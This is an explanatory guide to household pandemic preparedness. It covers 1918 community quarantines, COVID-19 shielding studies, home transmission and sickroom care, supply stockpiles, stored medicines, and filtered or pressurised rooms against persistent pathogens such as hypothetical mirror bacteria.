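Households that stay home often run out of money before food. Economists estimated early in the COVID-19 pandemic that people could do about 37 per cent of American jobs entirely from home. Those jobs paid more than average, so people who had to go out tended to have less saved. Governments can help people afford to stay home. *The cost of implementing the COVID-19 shielding policy in Wales* describes the support for medically vulnerable people in Wales, which included food parcels, prescription deliveries and sick pay. A furlough scheme paid most people who could not work from home 80 per cent of their wages.

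Infection can spread between two homes when a child moves between separated parents, or when a grandmother who lives elsewhere needs help with washing. The adults in both homes need to agree on precautions, because everyone is exposed to the risks taken by the less careful home.

In *Personal Pandemic Preparedness*, Ånestrand (2025), a self-described non-expert, asks readers whether they have savings, could work from home and could order food. Most of the guide lists protective equipment costing $120 to $180 a person. Ånestrand suggests 20 to 30 replacement filters for a reusable respirator, but this is far more than most people need, and some of that money would be more useful as savings.

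### Communities that cut themselves off in 1918

During the influenza pandemic of 1918, a few American communities kept the disease out for months by keeping outsiders away. Markel, Stern and colleagues (2006) call this protective sequestration in *Nonpharmaceutical Influenza Mitigation Strategies, US Communities, 1918–1920 Pandemic*. They searched the records for places that had escaped the deadly autumn wave and found six that had no more than one influenza death while their precautions lasted.

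The best-known example is Gunnison, a Colorado mountain town of 1,329 people. On 31 October the county physician ordered barricades on the main roads. Rail passengers who got off had to quarantine for two days, later five. Residents could leave but had to quarantine to return. Goods still arrived by train.

The town had no confirmed cases while the order was in force, and the surrounding county had two. One was a woman who had gone to the station to meet her infected sister, according to the *DTRA Final Influenza Report* (2015), a longer history of these communities. She died on 4 November. Officials in nearby Montrose, which took many of the same measures, reopened the schools on 2 December. Twenty-six new cases appeared within days, and the schools closed again.

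Gunnison's isolation was fragile. On the first day, officials released the quarantined passengers within three hours because the county physician had no legal power inside the towns. The passengers agreed to isolate in private homes, and another doctor soon received full authority. Police jailed two motorists who drove past a barricade. By late December people were restless, and the doctor in charge resigned over a plan to reopen the schools. The schools reopened on 20 January, and the quarantine ended on 5 February, after 97 days. Influenza arrived in March, causing at least 140 cases, nearly all of them mild, and at least five deaths.

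Two naval bases near San Francisco show how much a few exceptions to a quarantine can matter. Yerba Buena, an island with about 6,000 people, closed on 23 September and had no cases in the 59 days before it reopened. Boats brought supplies, but their crews had to stay 20 feet from the sailors on the dock. New recruits wore masks and spent several days in a separate camp. At Mare Island, commanders confined the enlisted men but let officers and shipyard workers come and go, and the Navy kept sending recruits. An epidemic began there in early October. A household that stays home while one adult commutes is exposed in a similar way.

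*Role of Nonpharmaceutical Interventions during 1918–1920 Influenza Pandemic, Alaska, USA* (Khakurel, Sattenspiel and Mamelund, 2025) identified eight Alaskan communities that restricted travel or quarantined arrivals and recorded no deaths from influenza or pneumonia in the first wave. Some posted armed guards on the trails. Cape Nome quarantined the passengers of a steamship on 20 October but released them three days later because none had symptoms. Deaths began within two weeks and reached 334, or 8.5 per cent of the population.

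These histories probably overstate how well isolation works. Markel and colleagues looked for places that had escaped, and they say they cannot prove that precautions protected any of them. Khakurel and colleagues grouped Cape Nome and another town, both of which had first tried to keep influenza out, with places that fought an outbreak already under way. This helps explain why all eight communities in the other group succeeded.

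The successful places also had advantages most households lack: weeks of warning, few routes in, officials who could turn people away, and freight that kept coming. Gunnison's ranchers produced some of their own food. A household can quarantine arrivals and keep its distance from delivery crews, as these places did, but it still depends on the people who grow and transport its food.

Isolation only postponed the risk, since influenza reached both Gunnison and Yerba Buena after they reopened. In 1918, the delay helped them avoid the worst wave. Today, a delay could also give a household time to get a vaccine.

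### When to start staying home

At the growth rate in RAND's fast scenario, infections roughly quadruple in a week. If a household doesn't change its habits, its exposure grows at the same pace, so a family that starts staying home a week earlier avoids about three-quarters of the exposure it would have had by the later date.

A family that withdraws too early also uses up food, patience and perhaps wages each week, and most alarming new outbreaks never become pandemics. It is sensible to start with easier steps, such as refilling prescriptions and wearing respirators in crowded places, once a deadly new disease is spreading between people in several countries. The family can wait to take the harder step of staying home until there is evidence of local spread. In RAND's silent scenario, local cases would appear too late to guide that decision, so it would be better to act on warnings from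 sewage or airport testing.

It helps to agree beforehand on these triggers, who will collect the children, and which relatives will move in. Anyone who joins the household later should first spend some days apart from the others. Nobody would know at first how many days are enough for a new disease, and at Cape Nome three days without symptoms were too few.

### Shielding during COVID-19

In March 2020 the British governments advised people at the highest medical risk to stay at home and avoid face-to-face contact, a policy called shielding. About 2.25 million people were on England's list. In *The impact of shielding on COVID-19 hospitalisations and deaths during 2020*, Filipe, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2026) fitted a model of the epidemic to the health records of 24 million patients and to surveys of how many people respondents met. They estimated that by December 2020 shielding had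 prevented about 9,100 hospital admissions and 2,800 deaths among people on the list, reductions of 25 and 23 per cent.

Those reductions were in addition to the effect of the lockdowns, because the comparison was with people of the same age who also had to stay home much of the time. However, the model is built on the assumption that fewer contacts mean fewer infections, so it can estimate the size of the benefit but not test whether there was one.

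A direct comparison in Wales found no protective effect from shielding. *Evaluation of the UK's COVID-19 public health policy Shielding* (Snooks, Akbari and colleagues) followed 123,293 people on the shielding list and 120,997 others of similar age, sex and past use of emergency care. Within a year, 6.1 per cent of the shielded group and 6.2 per cent of the other group had tested positive. COVID-19 killed 1.1 per cent of the shielded group and 0.8 per cent of the others.

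The higher death rate is a poor guide to whether shielding worked, because the shielded group was frailer to begin with. The similar infection rates are also hard to interpret. More of the shielded group were tested (38.6 per cent, compared with 32.9 per cent), so testing probably detected more of their infections. More of them also had an infection that doctors suspected they had caught in hospital (1.1 per cent, compared with 0.6 per cent). If all those suspected cases are among the positive tests, leaving them out gives infection rates of 5.0 per cent with shielding and 5.6 per cent without, a small advantage for shielding.

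*Shielding advice and its association with mortality in the COVID-19 pandemic* (Zarif, Joy and colleagues, 2022) compared English patients whose doctors had recorded advising them to shield with others who had the same diagnoses. The shielded group had half the other group's risk of death for three weeks, then a 54 per cent higher risk for the next nine. Shielding may have delayed some deaths, but such a sharp reversal suggests the groups differed in ways the matching did not account for.

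Shielding probably helped somewhat, but much less than complete isolation would have. Many people on the shielding list still had to go to hospital, where a fitted respirator would have been most useful. Most also lived with someone who went out. The official letters told them to keep apart from their relatives indoors, which is very hard in a small flat. A vulnerable person is safer if the whole household cuts its contact with other people.

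### How often infection spreads at home

The household secondary attack rate is the share of household members who catch an infection from the first person infected at home. *Household Transmission of SARS-CoV-2* (Madewell, Yang and colleagues, 2020) pooled 54 studies from the first year of COVID-19 and found a rate of 16.6 per cent. Spouses caught the virus more often than other relatives, and adults more often than children. The rate was higher when the first patient had symptoms.

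Later variants spread more easily. The same team's *Household Secondary Attack Rates of SARS-CoV-2 by Variant and Vaccination Status* (2022) gives rates of 36.4 per cent for Alpha, 29.7 per cent for Delta and 42.7 per cent for Omicron. A Danish study, *Household transmission of SARS-CoV-2 Omicron variant of concern subvariants BA.1 and BA.2*, found a rate of 41 per cent for BA.2 in homes of four people, so on average the first patient infected 1.2 of the other three within a week.

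Even with Omicron, more than half of the people who lived with a patient escaped infection, although vaccination and earlier infections protected some of them. Protecting the rest of the household can therefore still be worthwhile after one person falls ill. If all contacts received the same dose, it would be 0.18 quanta for a 16.6 per cent attack rate and 0.56 for 42.7 per cent, using the same formula as the earlier calculations. At doses that low, a measure that cuts exposure tenfold also cuts infections nearly tenfold. But doses vary between homes, and in some they would be many times higher.

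### Looking after someone who is ill

Families who separated the patient had fewer infections in a study from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Baker, Nakayama and colleagues interviewed 183 households with an Omicron case for *SARS-CoV-2 B.1.1.529 (Omicron) Variant Transmission Within Households* (2022). Where the patient isolated, 41 per cent of the others became infected, compared with 68 per cent where the patient did not. Where the patient wore a mask at home, the figure was 40 per cent, compared with 69 per cent where the patient did not. The families chose what to do, and those who isolated the patient may have had bigger homes or been more careful in other ways, so the true effects could be smaller.

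Separation works best if it starts early. Wang and colleagues studied 124 Beijing families in early 2020. The odds of spread were 79 per cent lower in families whose members wore masks at home before the first patient had symptoms. Masks worn only after the illness began made no clear difference. The confidence interval for early masks was wide, and families reported their habits from memory, but the result fits what is known about spread before symptoms.

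Isolation prevents fewer infections the later it starts. Assuming the Omicron rate of 43 per cent and perfect isolation once it begins, 24 per cent of the others would still become infected if half the dose had already reached them, and 11 per cent if only a fifth had. In a dangerous pandemic, a person with a sore throat should therefore move to a separate room at once rather than wait for a test result. Someone who has had a risky exposure outside the home could sleep apart for a few days even without symptoms.

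The sickroom should have the filter, a door that shuts and, ideally, its own bathroom. Other people can leave meals outside the door and stay away until the patient has collected them and closed it again. If everyone has to share a bathroom, the patient should wear a mask on the way there, and the household should air the room with the extractor fan or an open window for a while before anyone else goes in.

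In a home with one bedroom, the patient can have it and everyone else can sleep in the living room. If that is impossible, the best remaining options are to run an air filter beside the patient, open a window and wear respirators for as many hours as people can manage.

One person should do all the caring, preferably someone who is immune or at low risk of severe illness. If the care involves a total dose of 3 quanta, a single carer has a 95 per cent chance of infection. If two people split the work, each has a 78 per cent chance, and the average number of infections rises from 0.95 to 1.55. At a total dose of 0.3 quanta, splitting the work makes almost no difference to that average, but either carer could still pass the infection to the rest of the family. The carer should put on a respirator before entering the patient's room, take it off only after leaving, and keep some distance from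 the others. The patient, if well enough, should also wear one while the carer is in the room.

Tests can identify COVID-19 or influenza, but a negative result does not confirm or rule out a new disease. Tests for a new pathogen may take weeks to reach households, and even a good test can miss an infection in its first days.

A thermometer and a pulse oximeter, a fingertip clip that estimates blood oxygen, work whatever the cause of the illness. Oximeters can read too high on dark skin, so a normal reading should not outweigh obvious trouble breathing. Anyone who is struggling for breath, is confused or has blue or grey lips needs emergency care, as does a usually healthy person with an oxygen reading of 92 per cent or less.

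### From 72 hours to 20 weeks

Official advice on supplies mostly covers short emergencies. In March 2025 the European Commission urged households to be able to manage for at least 72 hours. Sweden and Norway advise a week, and Germany suggests ten days. American checklists for pandemic influenza in the 2000s advised two weeks of food and water.

These periods make sense for a storm or a cyberattack, when people need to cope until help arrives, but a pandemic can last much longer. Davey and Glass (2008), in *Rescinding Community Mitigation Strategies in an Influenza Pandemic*, noted that the first vaccine for a new influenza strain might take at least 20 weeks and supplies would then arrive over many months. Three days of food would cover about 2 per cent of a 20-week wait.

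Few homes have room for 20 weeks of food. Four weeks is a reasonable compromise because it covers the worst part of a local wave, or lets a family shop once a month. The table shows one way to feed two adults and two school-age children for four weeks. It assumes they need an average of 2,000 kilocalories per person per day, or 224,000 in total.

| Food | Quantity for four weeks | Energy (kcal) |
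|---|---|---|
| Rice, pasta, oats and flour | 35 kg | 126,000 |
| Dried beans and lentils | 8 kg | 27,000 |
| Cooking oil | 3 litres | 24,000 |
| Peanut butter or nuts | 2 kg | 12,000 |
| Tinned fish and meat | 6 kg | 11,000 |
| Tinned vegetables and fruit | 20 kg | 10,000 |
| Whole milk powder | 2 kg | 10,000 |
| Sugar | 1 kg | 4,000 |

This comes to about 77 kg, and 20 weeks' worth would weigh nearly 400 kg. To prevent waste, the family should adjust the list to what it already eats, use the oldest packets first and replace them as it goes. Buying gradually in normal times avoids adding to panic buying later. Babies may need formula, and pets need food.

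Most of that food needs cooking. In a power cut, the family could eat for a week without heat on the tins, peanut butter, milk powder and about 3.5 kg of the oats, soaked in water. They could also cook on a camping stove, but only outdoors, because the fumes can kill people inside.

| Other supplies | Quantity for four people |
|---|---|
| Water for drinking and cooking | 168 litres (3 litres each a day for two weeks) |
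| Regular prescriptions | 90 days if possible, and at least 30 |
| Soap, toilet paper, period products, nappies | Four weeks |
| Paracetamol and rehydration salts | Enough for everyone to be ill for a week |
| Thermometer and pulse oximeter | One of each |
| Torches, batteries, radio, phone power bank | Enough for a week of power cuts |
| Fitted respirators | One each, with a spare pair of filters |

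Water is the bulkiest item here and the one a household is least likely to need, since water systems mostly kept working through COVID-19. A family short of space could start with a week's supply, 84 litres. Flushing toilets and washing take much more water, which can come from a bath filled at the first sign of trouble.

Stocking up on prescription medicine deserves the most effort. Many doctors and insurers limit how much they supply at a time, so patients may have to ask for a 90-day prescription or refill each one as soon as the rules allow. Nobody should skip doses to build up a reserve. Insulin has to stay cool, and people who depend on electrical medical equipment need a plan for power cuts.

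### Antibiotic kits and stored medicines

American officials once considered giving every household a sealed kit of antibiotics in case of an anthrax attack. A trial of the idea is still the best evidence on whether families can keep emergency drugs without misusing them, although anthrax is a bacterial disease that does not normally spread between people. According to CDC's *Emergency MedKit Evaluation Study Summary* (2007), households in the St. Louis area received a five-day supply for each member and were instructed to leave it sealed unless health officials told them to open it. Researchers asked for the kits back after two, four or eight months.

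Of the 4,076 households that completed the study, 97 per cent returned their kits. Another 125 had lost them and five refused to give them back. Only four households reported using the drugs, two of them for a sore throat. Nearly everyone wanted to keep a kit at home and would have paid an average of $23 a person.

These good results came from an easy test. The households received money for taking part, knew that someone would collect the kit, and had it for eight months at most, during which no anthrax scare happened. Families who had owned a kit for five years might be more tempted to open it when a child was feverish and rumours were spreading. Three per cent of households lost their kits within months, which suggests that many kits would be missing by the time of an attack.

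Advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) remained doubtful about home antibiotic kits for anthrax. Security Magazine's *FDA Skeptical About Anthrax Kit Access* (2012) reports that they feared misuse and thought kits might lead people to believe an attack was imminent. In *Prepositioning Antibiotics for Anthrax* (2012), the Institute of Medicine, an American scientific advisory body, recommended against home kits for the general public because of cost, lack of flexibility and the risk of misuse. It found that anthrax symptoms probably take at least four days to appear, which gives officials some time to hand out drugs from central stores. It made an exception for people who could not otherwise get antibiotics quickly.

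The case for storing drugs is even weaker for an unknown pandemic. Antibiotics do not work against viruses. Oseltamivir (Tamiflu) works against influenza and Paxlovid against COVID-19, but neither is likely to help against an unrelated virus, and a new strain of either virus could be resistant. Both drugs work best when started within days of the first symptoms. A household that stocks them has to guess which disease will come, whereas a respirator filters particles of any kind. Some people at high risk may have good reason to ask a doctor about keeping an influenza antiviral, because influenza is a danger every winter.

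Self-treatment can also do harm. *Antimicrobial Postexposure Prophylaxis for Anthrax* (Shepard, Soriano-Gabarro and colleagues, 2002) surveyed people who took preventive antibiotics after the American anthrax letters of 2001. Fifty-seven per cent reported side effects, though few were serious, and only 44 per cent kept to the 60-day course. Antibiotics can also cause dangerous allergic reactions and severe bowel infections. Paxlovid interacts with many common medicines, including some for cholesterol and blood clots.

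Fear makes people take greater risks. In March 2020 a man in Arizona died after swallowing a fish-tank cleaner that contained chloroquine, a malaria drug that politicians had promoted as a treatment for COVID-19. Leftover antibiotics pose a less obvious danger, because patients who take them may believe they are treating the illness and put off going to hospital.

The medicines most worth storing are ordinary ones that help whichever pathogen is responsible. Paracetamol eases fever and pain, and rehydration salts replace the water and salts lost through vomiting or diarrhoea. Many cold and flu remedies also contain paracetamol, so the carer should write down every dose to avoid giving too much.

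## Sealed and filtered rooms for pathogens that persist outdoors

In RAND's saturating scenario, the pathogen is in the outdoor air. That air leaks into every house, so even a family with stored food and no visitors would inhale it.

Defenders usually cite mirror bacteria, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life. Predators and immune systems might fail to recognise them, so they could spread through soil, water and air and infect people, animals and plants. No one is known to have made them, and the scientific consensus is against doing so.

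### How clean the air would have to be

Patel and colleagues assume that a single bacterium is enough to infect someone and that outdoor air contains an average of 10,000 bacteria per cubic metre over the first year. A person who breathes one cubic metre an hour would inhale about 88 million that year. Reducing that to one requires roughly 100-million-fold protection, averaged over all hours, including those spent asleep, at work and outdoors. The 10,000 figure is a rough guess, a hundredth of the level of ordinary bacteria in the air of populated areas.

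Horn, a co-author of the RAND report who has started a company to sell shelters, wants filters that let through no more than one bacterium in 100 trillion. That is about a million times stricter. Horn assumes a thousand times as many bacteria outdoors and accepts only a 1 per cent chance that even one gets in. The rest of the gap comes from counting all the air a four-person shelter draws in, rather than the air one person breathes. Nobody knows which assumptions are closer to the truth, and a household could not meet even the less strict standard with ordinary equipment.

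### Sealing, recirculating and pressurising

Taping up a room slows the entry of outdoor air but does not clean that air. At half an air change an hour, the pathogen concentration in a room reaches half the outdoor level in 1.4 hours. In tracer-gas experiments on 12 buildings, tape around a bathroom door and plastic over the window cut the air exchange rate by an average of 34 per cent, which would lengthen that time to 2.1 hours.

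The delay is useful while a chemical cloud blows past, and official advice on sealing rooms is mainly meant for that situation. Sorensen and Vogt (2001), in *Will Duct Tape and Plastic Really Work?*, judged both materials suitable. In a companion report, *Expedient Respiratory and Physical Protection*, they advised against laying a wet towel along the bottom of the door, because tape seals the gap better. But the *Shelter-in-Place Instructions* from Manitowoc County, Wisconsin, describe a sealed room as a temporary measure. Against a pathogen that stays in the air for months, a delay of an hour or two provides almost no protection.

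An air purifier inside the room helps more, because it removes particles as they leak in. A positive-pressure room keeps most particles from leaking in. A fan draws in outdoor air through a high-efficiency filter and raises the pressure in the room slightly, so air flows out through the gaps instead of in. A powered respirator works the same way.

RAND's formula covers all three arrangements:

protection factor = (F + S + L) / (S × (1 − E) + L)

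S is the filtered air supplied from outside and L is the unfiltered air that leaks in, both in air changes per hour. F is the rate at which a purifier cleans the air already in the room, and E is the share of particles that the supply filter catches. The table applies the formula to a 30 m³ bedroom with two people, a purifier that adds 10 air changes per hour and a supply filter that catches 99.97 per cent of particles. It assumes no bacteria settle or die.

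| Room | Protection factor | Carbon dioxide (ppm) |
|---|---|---|
| Windows shut, 0.5 air changes leak in | 1 | 2,800 |
| Taped up, 0.1 leak in | 1 | 12,400 |
| Windows shut, with purifier | 21 | 2,800 |
| Taped up, with purifier | 101 | 12,400 |
| Filtered supply of 2 air changes, nothing leaks in | 3,300 | 1,000 |
| Filtered supply, 0.01 leak in | 190 | 1,000 |
| Filtered supply and purifier, 0.01 leak in | 1,100 | 1,000 |

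Sealing a room improves protection but also traps carbon dioxide unless the room has a filtered air supply. Even with a filtered supply, a small inward leak greatly lowers the protection factor. In the table, a leak of 0.3 m³ an hour lowers it from 3,300 to 190.

### RAND's two designs

Patel and colleagues sketch a shelter for important officials in a converted warehouse or gymnasium. The outer walls would be sealed, and incoming air would pass through two high-efficiency filters in a row. Workers would wear respirators in the main space and take them off only to eat and sleep, in pressurised tents with a further filter. If each filter catches 99.99 per cent of particles and nothing leaks in, the main space has a protection factor of 200 million and the tents 4 trillion.

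Everyone else would get a kit for their own house, containing sealants, a ventilation unit that fits a doorframe, and a tent-like liner for one room. The kit follows the same layout, but Patel and colleagues expect it to be less reliable.

These protection factors are calculated and depend heavily on the assumption that no air leaks in. If a thousandth of an air change per hour leaked into the warehouse, its protection factor would fall from 200 million to about 2,000. Patel and colleagues list leakage in wind and around doors as an open question. They know of no structure that anyone has tested to their requirement.

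A wind gust of about 46 km/h can exert 100 pascals of pressure on a wall, which may exceed the pressure inside and force air in through the gaps. Horn therefore puts an inflatable tent inside a garage, barn or large living room. An engineering professor told Horn that no particle could get in against the outward flow, but Horn found no experiments testing this at the level required.

Views also differ on how well stacked filters work. Horn cites tests at the Los Alamos laboratory in which filters in series cut plutonium dust a trillionfold on average and ten-billionfold at worst. Patel and colleagues urge caution, citing Los Alamos research from the 1970s that suggested each additional filter adds less than the one before.

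Horn expected the first tents to hold four people and sell for $39,000, but had not built one when the proposal appeared. Off-grid power would add about $12,000 in a sunny place, and food $1,200 per person per year. Some of these figures come from suppliers' quotes, and others are Horn's estimates, checked with a quick search and a chatbot.

### Getting in and out

If someone opening the door of a 30 m³ room lets in one cubic metre of outdoor air carrying 10,000 bacteria, each person inside would inhale about 170 of them before the air cleared at RAND's removal rate of two air changes an hour. RAND's limit is one bacterium inhaled in a year. Shelters therefore need an air lock that cleans both the air and the surfaces of whatever comes through. The best precedent Horn found is in laboratories that raise germ-free animals, where staff sterilise the connecting tunnels with hydrogen peroxide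 vapour.

Protecting people outdoors is harder still. At RAND's average outdoor concentration, someone wearing a half-mask with a protection factor of 200 would use up the year's allowance in 72 seconds. The best protective suit Horn found has a factor of more than 50,000, which would allow about five hours outside per year. Patel and colleagues want vital workers to spend four hours a day outside, or 1,460 hours a year, which by their formula requires a factor of about 15 million. (They give 43.8 million, which corresponds to 4,380 hours.) They suggest a gastight suit with its own closed air supply but have no estimate of how well it would perform.

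A shelter has to take in food and water and get rid of waste. Horn's shelter would eject up to 50 litres of waste a day with no backflow. Patel and colleagues think that sealed containers, boiling and cooking would probably keep food and water safe, but they are not confident. One reader of Horn's proposal objected that the main danger of mirror bacteria is to the food supply, which a shelter does not protect. If crops failed for years, stored food would only postpone that problem.

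### Improvised rooms and respirators

No government could stockpile purpose-built clean rooms for everyone, so some biosecurity grant-makers want instructions for making one from fans, filters, tape and blankets. By the end of 2027, they aim to have a tested guide that lets untrained households cut particles at least 1,000-fold for seven days or more. In quick informal tests with just tape and towels, researchers cut particles of the hardest-to-filter sizes about 30-fold. Bacteria are usually larger and easier to catch, so the same room might do better against them. Specialists ran these tests briefly, though, so the results are weak evidence of how much protection a frightened family could maintain for a week.

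How well either reduction protects people depends on how contaminated the outdoor air is. If the air held one infectious bacterium per ten cubic metres, a person breathing it for a week would inhale about 17. A 30-fold reduction would leave a 43 per cent chance of infection, and a 1,000-fold reduction 1.7 per cent. At RAND's average of 10,000 per cubic metre, people in the 1,000-fold room would still inhale about 240 a day. Such a room would not protect anyone through RAND's year, but it could give people more time while contamination was low, or form one layer of a better shelter.

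One blogger's attempt to pressurise a British flat shows some of the practical difficulties. In *Sealing my House Against Pathogens*, chillphysicsenjoyer describes tape that would not stick to brick, a tarpaulin that was tiring to hold in place, and planning rules that prevented cutting a hole for the duct. Rigid insulation foam fitted the window better, but the blogger had not yet found a way to seal it to the wall or connect a fan.

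Maintaining a pressure difference is easier when the incoming air does not have to be as clean. In a manufactured home tested by NREL, a US government energy laboratory, a cheap window fan blowing outdoor air into the living area helped keep the pressure there higher than in a sickroom. The fan needed no filter because the pathogen was coming from the patient, but a household facing contaminated outdoor air would need one.

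The grant-makers also want a design for a homemade respirator that uses only items found in more than 80 per cent of American homes and cuts particles 1,000-fold for four hours. That is very ambitious, given that factory-made elastomeric respirators with N95 filters averaged a protection factor of 36 on people who had not passed a fit test. Sorensen and Vogt report that improvised face coverings could cut aerosols about 30-fold, but that leakage around the edges reached 63 per cent. With that much leakage, the protection factor can't exceed 1.6, however good the cloth. Buying a reusable respirator in advance is a much safer plan.

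### What a particle counter can verify

A particle counter can show whether a clean room is working. Professional models cost thousands of dollars, but a consumer model costs about $70. It does not need to be accurate in absolute terms, because the protection factor is the ratio of the outside reading to the inside reading.

A cheap sensor can compare particle concentrations that differ by up to about 500- to 1,000-fold. When the outdoor air is clean, it can only measure much smaller differences, because a 30-fold reduction from 10 micrograms per cubic metre leaves only 0.3, which many displays round to zero. To get around this, testers fill the space outside the clean room with fine salt particles or run the sensor for longer.

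They can also measure a large reduction one stage at a time. Suppose a first filter cuts the particles 20-fold, a second cuts what remains 167-fold, and the air in the clean room has 30 times fewer particles than the air behind the second filter. Multiplying the three ratios gives a total reduction of about 100,000-fold. Such tests need very dirty air, so the tester should run them from outside the room.

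This equipment can't confirm that a room meets RAND's requirement. If the test air held 10 million particles per cubic metre and the room cut them 100-million-fold, a professional counter that samples 28 litres a minute would detect about one particle every six hours. Once anyone moved in, dust from clothes and bedding would far outnumber those particles. Counters also can't distinguish a bacterium from a speck of salt, so they can show that a filter or seal has failed but not that the air is safe.

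### Israel's sealed rooms in 1991

Israel used masks and sealed rooms on a national scale during the Gulf War, when people feared that Iraqi missiles would carry chemical weapons. At each alert, residents put on government-issued gas masks and went into rooms they had sealed with tape. The missiles carried only conventional explosives, so the episode is evidence of how people used the equipment, but not of how well it would have protected them.

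According to *The day Israel's wars changed forever*, the missiles directly killed two people, and estimates of indirect deaths range from 11 to 74. *Untoward effects of gas masks during Persian Gulf war* (1991), a letter from doctors, reports that seven people suffocated because they left the plastic seal on the mask's filter. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Israel Issues New Warning on Use of Gas Masks* (1991), the mistake was so common because people put the seals back on after each alert to make the filters last longer, then forgot to remove them at the next one. Officials responded by telling everyone to throw the seals away.

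*Emergency preparedness and response in Israel during the Gulf War* (Barach, Rivkind and colleagues, 1998) reports an abrupt rise in deaths from suffocation, heart attacks and strokes on the first day, when one alert lasted 140 minutes. Fear alone, rather than the masks, could have caused some of the heart attacks. Barach and colleagues fault planners for not foreseeing the need for better-fitting masks, hands-on practice and separate advice for older people.

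The health ministry counted eight deaths in the first week among 4.7 million residents, or about one in 590,000. That risk would have been acceptable if the masks had stopped a real gas attack. But Israelis wore them for minutes or hours at a time, and people living in a sealed room for months would have many more chances to make a fatal mistake.

### Carbon monoxide, stale air, heat and power cuts

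The war began in midwinter, and some families lit heaters in their sealed rooms. *Hyperbaric oxygen treatment for carbon monoxide intoxication acquired in the sealed room* (1991) describes six people who needed pressurised oxygen for carbon monoxide poisoning, all of whom recovered. Nobody should burn anything in a sealed room, even a candle, and a generator has to stay outdoors, well away from the air intake. Plastic sheeting also burns, and taped doors slow an escape, so the room needs a smoke alarm, a carbon monoxide alarm and an exit that everyone can open in the dark.

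Carbon dioxide builds up even without a flame. Two resting adults in an airtight 30 m³ room raise the level by about 1,200 ppm an hour. With the 40 m³ of air per person per day used in Horn's filter calculation, it would settle at about 11,000 ppm, more than twice the American workplace limit of 5,000. In 1953 the US Navy kept 23 people at 15,000 ppm for 42 days on a submarine and found no decline in mental performance, but this doesn't show that such levels are safe for a baby or someone with lung disease. Supplying 10 m³ an hour per person would keep the level near 2,200 ppm, but would also send six times as many bacteria into the filter.

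Heat is harder to remove. Two resting adults give off about 200 watts, and 60 m³ an hour of air that is 5°C cooler than the room carries away only half of that. Arad, Epstein and colleagues (1991) tested protective hoods on 24 children in a sealed room at about 27°C and 75 per cent humidity. The air inside the hoods was 2°C warmer than the room.

If the power fails, the fan stops and the room loses its pressure almost at once. Even if outdoor air leaked in at only 0.1 air changes an hour, the concentration inside would reach about a tenth of the outdoor level within an hour, reducing the protection factor to about 10, however high it had been. A shelter therefore needs a battery that takes over automatically, a low-pressure alarm, and respirators within the occupants' reach.

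### What is ready for households

Plastic sheeting and tape are suited to a hazard that passes within hours, such as a chemical spill. Cutting and labeling the sheets in advance helps, as does opening the room and leaving when officials say the outdoor air is clean. For longer periods, shutting the windows and running a purifier gives a protection factor of perhaps 20 against particles from outdoors. This costs nothing extra for a household that already owns a purifier.

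Pressurised bedrooms are still a project for hobbyists and researchers. A hobbyist could usefully test one with a cheap particle counter and publish the results. But a family should not count on one for survival, or spend $39,000 on a tent that nobody has tested in the conditions it is meant for. Horn, who hopes to sell that tent, thinks most effort should go into preventing a mirror-bacteria disaster.

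## Which defences still work against an engineered pathogen

A household that buys equipment today cannot know which pathogen it will face, or whether someone will have altered it on purpose. The best-known argument for relying on physical barriers in that situation comes from Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who leads biosecurity grant-making at the charitable funder Open Philanthropy. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, he described a plan with "four pillars": protective equipment, protected buildings, early detection, and medical countermeasures such as vaccines and drugs. He expects medical countermeasures to end a catastrophe eventually, and the other three to keep people alive and essential services running until then.

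He argues for barriers because an attacker could choose from or alter more pathogens than anyone could list in advance, while vaccines and drugs work only against particular ones. Every pathogen has to enter the body to do harm, and breathing is the hardest route to block. Respirators and clean air, which researchers call pathogen-agnostic measures, should therefore remain useful against threats that nobody foresaw.

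Snyder-Beattie illustrates the defender's advantage with a thought experiment. If an attacker and a defender can each release a substance into a box with one person inside, the attacker probably wins. If ten people sit in ten connected boxes and the attacker infects one of them, the defender can save the other nine by putting up a wall.

### How much pathogens could vary

Experts disagree about how far engineering could take a pathogen beyond anything in nature. In Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina writes that viruses are typically very lethal or very contagious, but not both, because a virus that kills its host has less chance to spread. Ebola can kill up to 90 per cent of patients but needs close contact. Measles spreads more easily than any other virus but kills a much smaller share. Jetelina thinks this trade-off is very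 hard to get around. *Biosecurity Strategy* (Scharfman and Strahle, 2026) argues that AI-enabled engineering could bypass it, and that natural pathogens are probably a lower bound on what an engineered one could do.

Deadlier pathogens tend to spread less, but there are serious exceptions. Smallpox spread well and killed about three in ten of the people it infected, and untreated HIV kills nearly everyone it infects, but only after years in which they can pass it on. Most changes to a working organism make it work less well, so there is little reason to assume that an engineered pathogen would be at least as dangerous as natural ones.

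Kaelber (2026) argues in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* that AI tools already help moderately skilled people change existing viruses, but cannot invent a virus from nothing, and that anyone using them still needs physical supplies. Kaelber concludes that the near-term danger resembles that of natural pandemics, and that defence depends mainly on the ability to counter known viruses.

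This disagreement matters more to a government choosing which vaccines to develop than to a household, which faces the same initial lack of a vaccine whether the next pathogen is exotic or familiar. The 2009 influenza strain and the COVID-19 virus both came from well-studied families, but no vaccine for either was ready when it began to spread.

The case for respirators also does not depend on the risk of extinction, because they would be useful in far milder pandemics. Snyder-Beattie puts the chance of a biological catastrophe that threatens human survival at 1 to 3 per cent. *Exaggerating the risks*, a series of sceptical essays, argues that similar estimates are a bit too high.

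### Why medicines depend on the pathogen

A vaccine trains the immune system to recognise parts of a particular pathogen, and most antiviral drugs block one of its molecular parts, so neither is likely to help against an unrelated disease. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States spent well over $1 billion on more than 300 million doses of smallpox vaccine, which did not help against COVID-19. *Modernizing Civilian Defenses Against Biological Threats* criticises rules that reserve part of America's biodefence resources mainly for pharmaceuticals.

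Some antibiotics, however, treat many kinds of bacteria. Dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths among patients with severe COVID-19 by calming their immune response, and oxygen helps with many lung infections. But these treatments help people who are already infected, and oxygen and steroids help most in hospitals, which may be full.

Snyder-Beattie doubts that scientists could quickly make a vaccine against every threat. They have spent 40 years trying to make one for HIV. Bacteria are generally harder to vaccinate against than viruses, and the anthrax vaccine takes five doses. Against mirror bacteria, people might need antibiotics every day for life. He estimates that all of America's antibiotic production, including the share for farm animals, would cover about a tenth of the population.

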